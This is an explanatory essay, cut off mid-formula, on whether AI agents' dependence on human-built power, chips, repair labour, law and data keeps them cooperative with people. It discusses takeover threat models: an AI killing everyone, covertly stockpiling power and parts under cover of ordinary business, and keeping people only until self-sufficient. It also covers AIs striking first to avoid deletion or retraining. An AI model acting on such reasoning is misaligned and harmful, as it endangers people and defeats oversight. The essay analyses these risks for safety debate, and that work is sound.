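# Switching costs and dependence on human-built infrastructure as a tie between AI agents and humans

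## What could tie AI agents to humans, and when does such a tie break?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. All of them currently depend on chips, power stations, cooling equipment and cables that people make and maintain, and on the companies, laws and money that keep this infrastructure working. If AI systems become better than people at nearly all work, people will have little left to sell them. But as long as AI agents need human-built infrastructure, they might still have a reason to keep people alive and stay on good terms with them.

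An early version of this idea appears in Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863, in *Canterbury Pieces*), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler suggested that machines were evolving much as animals had and would one day be the superior race. He expected people to fare rather well under them, as horses and dogs do under humans. The machines "will treat us kindly", he wrote, because their existence depends on ours: they need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make new ones. If humans died out, he argued, machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Britain would be if they lost all their animals.

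Butler also saw that this tie could break. Machines depend completely on humans only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", that is, until machines can build machines without help. He first says that people will always do this work, but a few lines later he concedes that they may not, since they have every interest in handing it over. His letter ends, more than half in jest, with a call to destroy every machine.

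In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues against Butler's optimism. His argument is based on reciprocity, the exchange of favours between parties who expect to deal with each other again. A self-interested party helps another only if it expects to gain more than it gives up. An AI system about as capable as a person might well gain enough from helping people, but a far more capable one would gain little. Humans often cooperate with other humans but rarely with ravens, because ravens have so little to give back. AI systems could go on trading favours among themselves and leave people out. Hendrycks adds that competition would work against dependence itself, since selection would favour AI systems that can outcompete those that rely heavily on humans.

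The proposed answer to this argument is that AI agents depend on people. Even if people had nothing new to offer, they might still be worth keeping if doing without them meant replacing everything they already supply, including the work of running power stations. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists data and energy among the things AI systems get from people and their institutions, but warns against taking stable cooperation for granted. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this answer among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars, and argues that it fails as AI grows more capable. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a more conditional conclusion about Butler's conjecture. Some terms from economics help explain the disagreement.

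### Switching costs and sunk investments

A switching cost is what a party must spend or lose, once, to move from its present partner or system to another. Such costs arise, as Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains, whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Changing banks takes paperwork, changing software takes retraining, and changing airlines can mean starting again on frequent-flyer miles. A large switching cost can hold a buyer to a seller that no longer makes the best offer. (Biologists study another reason for partnerships to last, partner fidelity feedback, in which benefits return to a helper because its fortunes are joined to its partner's.)

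A relationship-specific investment is worth much more with one particular partner than with any other. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press installed for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day, when the next most interested publisher would pay at most $3,500. If the first publisher leaves, the owner of the press loses at least $2,000 a day.

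The press owner made the investment and so is exposed to losing it, while the publisher is exposed only to the extent that another press is hard to find. Likewise, people have paid for the data centres, power lines and chip factories that AI systems use, and they would bear the loss on that investment if AI agents stopped using them. The agents would be tied to people by their own cost of getting the same services some other way, not by the amount people had invested.

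That cost may have little to do with what people originally spent. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) calls a sunk investment, meaning past spending that can't be recovered, "essentially irrelevant" to a firm's later decisions, because the money is gone whether the firm stays or leaves. An irrecoverable cost that the firm has not yet paid does matter, because the firm can avoid it by staying. Suppose a power grid cost 100 to build and robots could now build an equivalent one for 15. The grid then adds only 15 to the cost of leaving, because that is what it would cost to replace.

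### When a party leaves

A simple rule puts these pieces together. Let v be the value a party gets each year from its present partner and v' the value it would get each year from the best alternative. Let S be the switching cost, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the party marks down future gains. An extra v' - v every year, without end, has a present value of (v' - v)/r. The party switches when

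(v' - v)/r > S.

If v = 8, v' = 10 and r = 10%, the alternative is better by 2 a year, and that stream of gains is worth 2/0.10 = 20 today. With a switching cost of 25, the party stays because the cost exceeds the gain. With a switching cost of 15, it leaves and comes out 5 ahead. In both cases the present partner has done nothing wrong and still delivers 8 a year.

The tie can therefore end abruptly, through a change on either side of the inequality. A technical advance that cuts S from 25 to 15 ends it at once, and so does a large enough rise in v'. With S at 25, the party has reason to leave only if the alternative is worth more than 10.5 a year. If that value rose from 8 to 10.4, someone who judged the tie by the party's conduct would still see a steady partnership, but at 10.6 the party would leave.

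Patience also weakens the tie, so AI agents that planned over very long horizons would be harder to hold than impatient ones facing the same switching costs. At a discount rate of 5%, the same 2 a year is worth 40, and a switching cost of 25 is no longer enough to keep the agent from leaving. But an alternative that might not last is worth less. If the extra 2 a year ran for only ten years, its value at 10% would be about 12.3, and a switching cost of 15 would be enough.

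The rule also assumes that the party knows what the alternative is worth. Usually it does not, and that uncertainty is a reason to wait. In Pindyck's example, a firm can enter a market at an irrecoverable cost of 33.3. It would earn 11.1 in the first period and then, with equal probability, either nothing or 44.4. On average, these earnings exactly cover the cost. But a firm that waits a period, and enters only if it would earn the 44.4, has an expected profit of 5.6. Entering at once gives up that 5.6, so the true cost of entry is 38.9.

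Firms do seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they don't invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business through long periods of losses. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, presents a theory in which the price that makes a firm enter a market is higher than the price that makes it leave, and the gap is significant even when sunk costs are small.

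Doubt about whether robots could run a chip factory would keep an AI agent dependent on humans for longer than the plain rule implies. But a successful trial would remove that reason to wait and also raise the expected value of the alternative. An agent that had already incurred the switching costs would not come back merely because conditions returned to what they were.

### What happened to the horses

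Butler compared the future of people to the position of the horse, and horses have since lost their main use. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of farm horses and mules in the United States peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and that fewer than 3 million draft animals remained by 1960. Tractors supplied about 11% of the horsepower on American farms in 1920 and 97% in 1960.

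Draft animals disappeared from farms slowly, over forty years, but farmers shifted most new investment away from them much sooner. By the mid-1920s, outside the worst of the Depression, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new investment in farm power. Farmers kept working the animals they had, which were a sunk investment, while breeders stopped producing enough young ones to replace them. The average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Falling horse prices also slowed the change, above all in the South, where tractors suited to cotton were only just arriving. In terms of the switching rule, cheaper horses reduced the advantage of switching to tractors.

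So a partnership can look healthy for years after the side that decides whether to renew it has stopped doing so. Data centres and chips wear out too, and each replacement is a chance to do things differently. Who builds and staffs the newest facilities would be a better sign of how firmly AI agents depend on people than who runs the old ones, which may stay in use only until they wear out.

The comparison with horses is imperfect, because horses did not build the tractors that replaced them. People would have to build, or at least begin building, whatever replaced their own work, and in principle they could decline, though Butler thought they would build it gladly. The United States still had about 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, after the need for their labour had gone. Almost all were kept for recreation, because people were fond of them.

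Mohseni makes the same distinction between exchange and "care". In the model, the AI is fully productive if people receive a large enough share of resources to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity drops to a fraction θ, which measures the AI's independence. Suppose people need 30% of all resources, both to sustain all three and to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that gives people this share keeps 70% of the resources at full productivity, while one that refuses keeps all of them at productivity θ. Even an AI that doesn't care about people gains by giving them the share as long as θ is below 0.7.

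Raw capability doesn't affect this comparison, because an AI system a thousand times more capable produces a thousand times more whether it pays or not. In this model, independence ends the exchange, and capability matters only to the extent that it brings independence or other advantages, which Mohseni assumes it does. People also might not get a bargain even if it would suit both sides. In Mohseni's illustration, people fall below their old standard of living while the AI still needs them, because the AI's bargaining power has grown. Some writers expect less trouble. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

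### Needing power, needing the grid and needing the people

"Dependence on humans" can mean several things, and much of the argument over Butler's conjecture depends on which one is meant. AI agents need electricity, which is a need for a function that any source of power can meet, whoever built it. They may also need a particular human-built asset, such as the grid that now feeds their data centres, because nothing else could supply as much power soon. Or they may need the people who run that grid, such as the control-room operators, the line crews, and the engineer who knows why one substation trips in hot weather.

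Infrastructure ties AI agents to living humans only if the agents need the people who run it. Agents that merely need electricity have no reason to care who generates it. Agents that need the grid have a reason to protect it, but if they could operate it themselves, they could keep the grid and dismiss the staff. The switching rule should therefore use the cost of doing without the staff. Suppose the switching cost is 25 if AI agents build a new grid and 15 if they learn to run the present one. The switching cost that protects the staff is then 15, even if the agents can't do without the grid.

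A post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because it would lose the people who keep the grid running and make its chips. Much of what these people know is unwritten, and engineers learn it through apprenticeship. The AI might work out this knowledge for itself, but it could not be confident that it had done so without testing the whole supply chain, and people would probably notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacture.

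The argument works well against a sudden massacre by an AI with long-term goals, though the post accepts that an AI without such goals might not care about its own survival. The argument gives much less support to Butler's word "kindly". The post considers whether an AI might enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned their skills, and replies that this would be hard with so many people in so many places. That is a practical obstacle, and it could shrink. Butler's own examples of well-treated dependants included cattle and sheep. An AI would also need only the people who do the necessary work and those who keep them fed, housed and trained, which today is a large part of the world economy but may not always be.

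AI would stop needing people altogether if it became what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient. Self-sufficient AI would have enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labour, even if a plague had killed everyone. It would still need electricity and chips as much as AI does now.

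## Which human work do AI systems depend on to keep running?

A running AI model is a very large file of numbers loaded onto chips in a data centre. Some people keep those chips powered, cooled and connected, and many more make the chips, build the machines that make chips, mine the raw materials and transport all of it. If they all stopped working today, some AI systems would fail within seconds and others within days, but many of the chips would stay usable for years.

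### Inside the data centre

Few people work in the data centres themselves. In 2024 JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. At Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, one of the developers expected more than 100 full-time jobs for technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that by November 2026 the site had about as much computing power as a million H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The staff has probably grown with the site, but even a thousand workers would be only one for every thousand H100s' worth of computing power.

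Much of the work people do to keep AI systems running is repair. According to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), something fails every 15 to 18 minutes on average in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The chips in a training run work in lockstep, so one faulty machine can leave thousands of others idle.

Wen and colleagues describe an AI system that Google uses to diagnose these faults. The system reads the test results, identifies which of a machine's more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty, and prescribes a repair for a technician to carry out. Often the technician only has to pull a part out and plug it back in. The machine then goes back for testing, and if it keeps failing, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. The system has cut downtime by 18.3% on Google's GPU machines. AI already does much of the diagnosis, but people do the physical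 repairs.

Most operators are more cautious than Google. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, which covers data centres of all kinds, 71% of respondents would trust a well-trained AI system to analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and only 16% would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment. However, 53% had trouble finding qualified staff, which gives operators a reason to give AI more control.

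People also cause many of the faults. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) found in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that 92% of operators at least partly blamed human error for their serious outages. Microsoft once left servers in a sealed capsule on the sea floor for two years. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) attributes the low rate to the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and to the absence of people bumping into equipment and pulling out cables.

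Nobody could repair the servers that failed, and more would have failed over a longer stay. The capsule also drew power from the shore, where people were still working. Even so, the experiment suggests that a data centre can run for a couple of years with nobody inside, as long as people outside keep supplying it.

### Electricity

The electricity supply would fail much sooner. When the grid goes down, batteries power a data centre for some minutes while its diesel generators start. The generators then run until the fuel on site runs out, often after a day or two. After that the data centre needs diesel deliveries, and Donnellan and colleagues warn that a grid failure can disrupt these too.

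The switch to backup power can also fail. Among operators who had suffered major power-related outages, 39% named the battery systems as a common cause, 34% the switches that transfer the load and 28% the generators. Without people to step in, some data centres would lose power within seconds of a grid failure and most of the others within days.

It is harder to say how long the grid would last without people, because nobody has tried leaving one unattended. Guesses range from days to months. Software already does much of the second-by-second balancing of supply and demand, and automatic switches cut off damaged lines. But people supply power stations with fuel, handle emergencies from control rooms and repair storm damage. Gas and coal plants would stop when their fuel ran out, while some hydroelectric plants might run for weeks or longer. After a general blackout, crews have to restart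 the grid piece by piece, beginning with the few power stations that can start without outside power.

Some data centres now have their own power stations. These data centres do not need the grid, but they still need fuel and people to run the turbines. Solar panels need no fuel and can last for decades. An AI system running on solar panels and batteries could keep running for years after the grid failed if something could replace worn-out parts, though it would probably be far smaller than today's systems.

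### Networks

Donnellan and colleagues found that damage to fibre and other cables outside the data centre was the leading cause of publicly reported outages in 2025. Repairs require crews on the ground and, for undersea cables, specialised ships. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives fibre work as an example of work that is hard to automate because it is so scattered. He describes people climbing poles to replace fibre and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect it.

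If cut cables isolated a data center, a model could keep running inside it but would lose its connection to users and to copies of itself elsewhere. Traffic can usually take another route around a cut cable, so if the power stayed on, a network without repair crews would probably fail gradually over months rather than all at once.

### Chips and the machines that make them

If every chip factory shut today, models already running would be affected only as existing chips wore out. Estimates of how long that would take vary widely. Respondents to an Uptime Institute survey replace their servers after about 41 months. SpaceDaily reports that Nvidia defends a working life of four to six years for AI chips, while critics, including the investor Michael Burry, think two or three is realistic. AI Impacts uses five to seven years.

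Owners often replace working chips to make room for better ones, so these figures mix chip failures with upgrades. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020 (cited in a blog post by Goedecke). Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full use.

If there were no new chips to buy, how long AI systems could keep running would depend on how often the old ones break. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and many of the faults need repair by the manufacturer. If a fraction f of the working machines fails in each period and none are repaired, the share still working after t periods is (1 - f)^t. The table applies this formula to the reported rates.

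| Failure rate | Still working after 1 year | Still working after 3 years | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year (Meta) | 91% | 75% | 7.3 years |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 78% | 48% | 2.9 years |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 54% | 16% | 1.1 years |

The IBM rows probably overstate the loss of chips, since many faults can be fixed with just a new cable or a reset. But the calculation leaves out power or cooling failures that stop a whole building at once. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimates that large systems need 5 to 20% spare capacity to absorb GPU failures even when people are there to fix them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, whereas a finished model can run on a handful. A shrinking stock of chips would therefore end large training runs long before it stopped the last copy of a model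 from running.

Replacing the chips means running the factories that make them, called fabs. Lee thinks that most routine tasks in a fab are already automated, and that people are there largely because machines break down and only certain engineers know the right settings. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Lee's intuition is about people, and Cotra expects AI systems to learn such skills faster, by training on the work itself or by trial and error.

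Fabs also depend on the companies that equip them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and its engineers help keep those machines running. An AI system that could do all the work inside a fab would still need ASML's spare parts, or some way of making them.

### Mining and transport

In a January 2026 post, Cotra traces the supply chain back to the mines that produce very pure quartz, the raw material for silicon wafers. Lee points out that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Even if robots did 99% of the work at each site, the last 1% would need people in many places.

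If mining stopped, it would affect running models last, after fabs had used up their stocks of material and data centres had worn out their chips. A halt in transport would affect them much sooner, because trucks deliver spare parts and diesel for the generators.

### How many people does it take?

In Asterisk, Cotra guesses that sustaining all the AI systems now running takes tens of millions of people. Lee replies only, "Yeah." Their agreement is some evidence, since they disagree about much else, but neither gives a calculation, so the figure is a shared hunch rather than an estimate in the usual sense.

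A data centre may have only 50 workers, but most of the labour that keeps AI systems running is elsewhere, in power stations, chip factories, mines and ports. Keeping today's models running for a week takes data centre staff, power workers and some fuel deliveries. Over twenty years, it also takes the chip industry and everything that supplies it.

Another problem, which Clara Collier raises in her Asterisk interview with Cotra, is that the chips and energy that support AI are very hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Some of the diesel a refinery worker produces may go to a data centre's generators, but most of it goes elsewhere. The number of people who now help keep AI running could therefore be far larger than the number needed if they did nothing else.

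Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain in detail, showing how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, and what people and robots each do. She suggests starting with how automated the fabs are today at TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, and then tracking how many people could die without affecting the AIs. She thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, partly because a thousand would be much easier to coerce or win over.

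Cotra suggests that, until robots can do everything, a largely automated AI civilisation might get by with thousands of people for the odd jobs. Lee expects it to need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because those jobs are spread all over the world.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

The AI Impacts post mentioned earlier argues that it probably would. The post responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has described losing a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". It argues that both sides could lose such a conflict.

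Chips are the post's hardest case. Each step in making them involves only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, and other organisations have struggled to copy what they do. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, because most people already have such hands and very few could run a fab.

A commenter at AI Impacts objects that the post never treats dependence on humans as a problem the AI could try to solve, and so misses obvious ways to reduce it. The commenter suggests imagining a person with the sort of influence that AIs may soon have, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without humans. That person would have quite a few options, such as approving an on-site power station, a warehouse of spare parts or a contract for repair robots, all of which could pass for ordinary business.

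Stockpiles would help most with the supplies that would run out soonest. Storing a few weeks' worth of diesel requires only tanks and money, solar panels with batteries would last much longer, and chips keep well in storage. But stockpiles only postpone the problem, and they are of little use unless something can carry a spare part to the right machine and install it.

Salvaging existing chips looks more promising. If everyone died, nearly all the world's chips would be available, and an AI might need only a small share of them. Suppose it could run on a tenth of today's stock. Without repairs, the stock would take about 24 years to shrink that far at Meta's failure rate, and about four to ten years at IBM's rates.

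Old hardware can do useful work. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster entirely from second-hand parts, including 128 GPUs of a type first sold in 2018, and ran it for a year. It could run a language model with 70 billion parameters. But people had to find the parts, stress-test the GPUs, throw out the weak ones and put the machines together. The old chips also used much more energy for the same output, and energy would be scarce in a world without power workers. So salvage eases the chip shortage, but it needs capable robots and worsens the electricity shortage.

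These objections change which human jobs give people the most protection, though they don't refute the post. The jobs AI systems would need done soonest, such as supplying power and swapping parts, are far easier to stockpile for or automate than chipmaking, which an AI might not need for years. An AI that had secured its own electricity and had robots able to do a technician's work could spend those years learning to make chips, perhaps cruder ones than today's. Commenters on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the version of the post on the forum LessWrong, make similar points. One suggests that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it, and another suggests that an AI able to kill everyone would already have secured its independence.

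According to the post, people would notice an AI's preparations. This is plausible if the AI acts alone and in secret, but less so if companies are automating chipmaking for profit anyway, as Cotra expects.

The argument also assumes that the AI knows it depends on humans, since dependence it hasn't recognized can't deter it. One LessWrong commenter imagines a system that seizes computing power and communications without thinking through the consequences, does terrible damage, and discovers only later, when it needs maintenance, that nobody is left to do it.

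The post gives an AI that plans ahead and knows its own needs a strong reason not to kill everyone yet, but not a reason to treat people well. That reason lasts only until the AI can replace human work, and depending on that work gives the AI a motive to replace it sooner. One LessWrong commenter expects a greedy AI to keep some people around, possibly for generations, because that would be the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did essential physical work for them.

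## Will AI agents keep needing human law, money and data?

An AI agent needs power, chips and repairs to keep running. To get much done in an economy, it also has to trade, so it needs other parties to keep their promises. Suppose an agent wants to rent a thousand chips for a year. A contract fixes what each side owes, and a payment system moves the money and records that it arrived. If the chips' owner has already pledged them to a lender, the agent can find that out from a public register. If the owner takes the money and rents the chips to someone else, a court can order compensation and send officers to collect it. Most traders never go to court, but they behave better because they know they could be sued.

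### Acting in someone else's name

In 2026 an AI agent can use these institutions only through a person or a company. American law has long let software make contracts, but it treats the software as a tool and whoever uses it as the party to the contract. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 upholds a contract formed by an "electronic agent" as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

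Money works in much the same way. American banks must collect a name, an address and an identification number from each new customer, who has to be a person or an organisation. When Visa and Mastercard launched payment services for AI agents in 2025, they tied each agent's credentials to a cardholder's account. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because whoever holds a secret key can spend the coins it controls, and a program can hold a key. An agent can therefore control money without a bank's permission, but it could not sue anyone who took the money.

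Several American states have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government entities to grant legal personhood to AI, weather, plants or astronomical objects, among other things. The accompanying definitions (Utah Legislature, 2024) cover the rights of persons "other than an individual", so Utah also can't give an AI the kind of personhood that companies have. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

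Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, and four have passed. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws for closing the question permanently, though a later legislature could repeal them.

Because a company is already a legal person, an AI that made all of a company's decisions would get much of what personhood offers without being a legal person itself. A bill in Ohio would close this route. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) explains that the bill, as introduced, would stop AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business.

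It is less clear what to do about an agent that no one is responsible for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines an AI system that keeps running for years after its owner dies, so there may be no one to sue if it causes harm. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. Personhood would then be a way to hold the agent accountable as well as a benefit to it.

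### Would contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the present legal position is dangerous. They consider an AI that can plan, has goals its owner does not share, and is strong enough that a fight with people could go either way. The owner may lawfully delete or retrain it at any time, and would have good commercial reasons to do so. The AI then has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein give each side a choice between attacking and ignoring the other, with these illustrative payoffs:

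| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if they had held back. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects to be deleted.

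A right not to be deleted might not be enough. If such a right left an obedient AI with 1,500 and the people who use it with 3,500, the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would do better than by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack on a passive opponent were worth only 3,999, there would be too little to share, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to accept the arrangement. People would also be granting the right voluntarily, and could take it back once it became burdensome.

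Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an hour of computing time in return for some vaccine research. In their example, each side gains 3 from an honest exchange, and courts make cheating unprofitable, so the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

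Peace is still not certain. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if either side expects the other to attack, it does better to attack too. They hope that granting AI agents rights would signal that people mean to cooperate.

The argument also depends on the gains from trade lasting, and discounting makes it weaker than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and write that it would generally just mean more rounds. But at a discount rate of d per round, even an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only about 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. That limit is equivalent to about 24% a year with one deal a day, but only 0.7% a year with one deal a month. An AI with a higher discount rate would do better to attack, however long trade could continue. Patience therefore favors peace in this model, although it also makes an AI agent more willing to accept switching costs.

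A known end to trade would be worse. In the last round, an AI that held back would give up 5,000 to earn 3, so it would attack. People who foresaw this would attack one round earlier, the AI would try to attack before they did, and cooperation would unravel back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein's result therefore requires that nobody knows in advance which round will be the last, but an AI with a firm date for its own self-sufficiency might know.

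The model also fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000, no matter how rich trade makes the two sides. In practice, an attacker would gain more from a richer victim.

### When people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing to offer. They argue that it might take a long time to reach that point because of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than others would. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because she can earn $500 from legal work in the half hour she saves.

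An AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, because that would free chips for work the AI values more, and people don't need AI chips to live. But an AI short of energy would compete with people for something they do need. Salib and Goldstein write that its incentive would then be to seize the world's energy and "let humans starve in the dark".

A commenter on *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a LessWrong post, objects that an AI can add copies of itself, whereas Alice has only so many hours. Salib and Goldstein answer that copies need chips and electricity, which are scarce. That is true, but chips can become cheaper. If Alice could buy software that did her taxes for $20, Betty could still get the job by charging $19, but she could not live on that. So there may always be some work for people, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work will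 pay enough to keep them alive.

Another argument does not depend on human labour. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, compares a future among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retired person has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots used the same law among themselves as with people. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that AIs would want legal protection against each other as well as against humans.

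Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs might have a reason to keep people inside a shared system of property rights. Alaska holds about $1 trillion of property, and the other 49 states could amend the US Constitution and take it. According to Assadi, they don't mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs with savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

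In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could take the property of people who produced nothing and spare everyone who still did useful work. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete too, so they would not want a rule that strips property from anyone who is no longer useful. This is a good reply if AI progress continues and old AIs keep both their savings and some influence. It is less convincing if owners can upgrade old AIs, or if the strongest AIs don't need the weaker ones' consent.

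Assadi says his argument works only if switching to a different system of property would cost AIs more than they gained. A single AI that outgrew all the others would have nobody to reassure. AIs that coordinated very well might agree to protect only AI property, which Assadi thinks is more likely if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly than if AIs join the economy gradually. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a harsher calculation, in which a powerful AI takes a person's property if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds what the person could produce with it.

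If Assadi is right, AI agents would need a trustworthy property system, but the judges and registrars could all be AIs. People would then depend on those AIs being reluctant to delete human names from the register. Laws like Utah's force an agent to go through a human or a company, but they also give AIs less reason to be reluctant, because they leave an agent with no property of its own to lose.

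### Traders who enforced their own deals

AI agents might be able to enforce their own agreements without human courts, as some human traders have come close to doing. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean through agents in distant ports, who could easily lie about the price they had got for a cargo. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in a 1993 article that the traders kept their agents honest by sharing news in letters and refusing to employ anyone who had cheated one of them. Around 1055 they learned that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him.

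The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described a modern case in a 1992 study of New York's diamond dealers. The dealers sealed large deals with a handshake and took disputes to their club's arbitrators. If a dealer refused to pay the arbitrators' award, the club could suspend him and spread the news to diamond exchanges abroad. For someone whose living depended on other dealers' trust, that was often a worse threat than a lawsuit.

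Both groups still depended on the state. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reread the Maghribi letters in 2012 and found that the traders also used courts. New York's courts could enforce the diamond club's awards, and the city's police guarded the street where the dealers kept their stones. The traders had replaced much of what judges do, but they relied on rulers for coins and protection against robbery.

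Salib and Goldstein doubt that informal enforcement would be enough for AI agents. They argue that it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, whereas an AI economy would be vast and full of strangers. AI agents could share records of bad conduct far faster than merchants could send letters, so informal enforcement might work in much larger communities. But unlike a merchant, who had only one name and one life, an AI could cheat and then come back as a fresh copy under a new name, unless new names were expensive or newcomers had to leave a deposit.

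Software can hold such deposits. A smart contract is a program that pays out automatically when certain conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. Two agents could use one to swap coins for a file without trusting each other or asking a judge. But the program can't detect whether a shipment of chips has arrived, so someone has to enter that information and might lie.

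Automatic enforcement does not always survive a crisis. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The program had run exactly as written, but most of Ethereum's users switched to a new version of the ledger that returned the money. Coins that track the dollar also depend on the ordinary financial system. Their issuers hold the reserves in banks and government bonds, and can freeze coins when a court or government orders it.

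AI agents probably need human courts less and less when they trade computing time, data and other digital goods with each other. Owners of buildings, power lines and chip factories still need human institutions, because a ledger can record who owns a building but can't keep anyone out of it. That protection depends on the police and the army, which human governments command for now.

### Does AI still need human data?

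Most of a language model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote. Unlike electricity, which a model needs whenever it runs, that text has to be learned only once. The books and web pages AI companies have already copied would remain useful even if nobody wrote another word, so dependence on human data would give AI agents a reason to keep people around only if they needed new data.

Some researchers once thought that AI would always need human data. In an influential experiment, published as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next one on the first model's output, and so on. Rare facts disappeared first, and then the text became incoherent, a process they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with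 tails of different colours.

The result depended on throwing the old data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each generation, the damage was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed in 2024 why keeping old data helps. In a simple statistical model, let E be the error of the first generation. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, the error after n generations is nE. If the data accumulate instead, the error is at most

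E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²),

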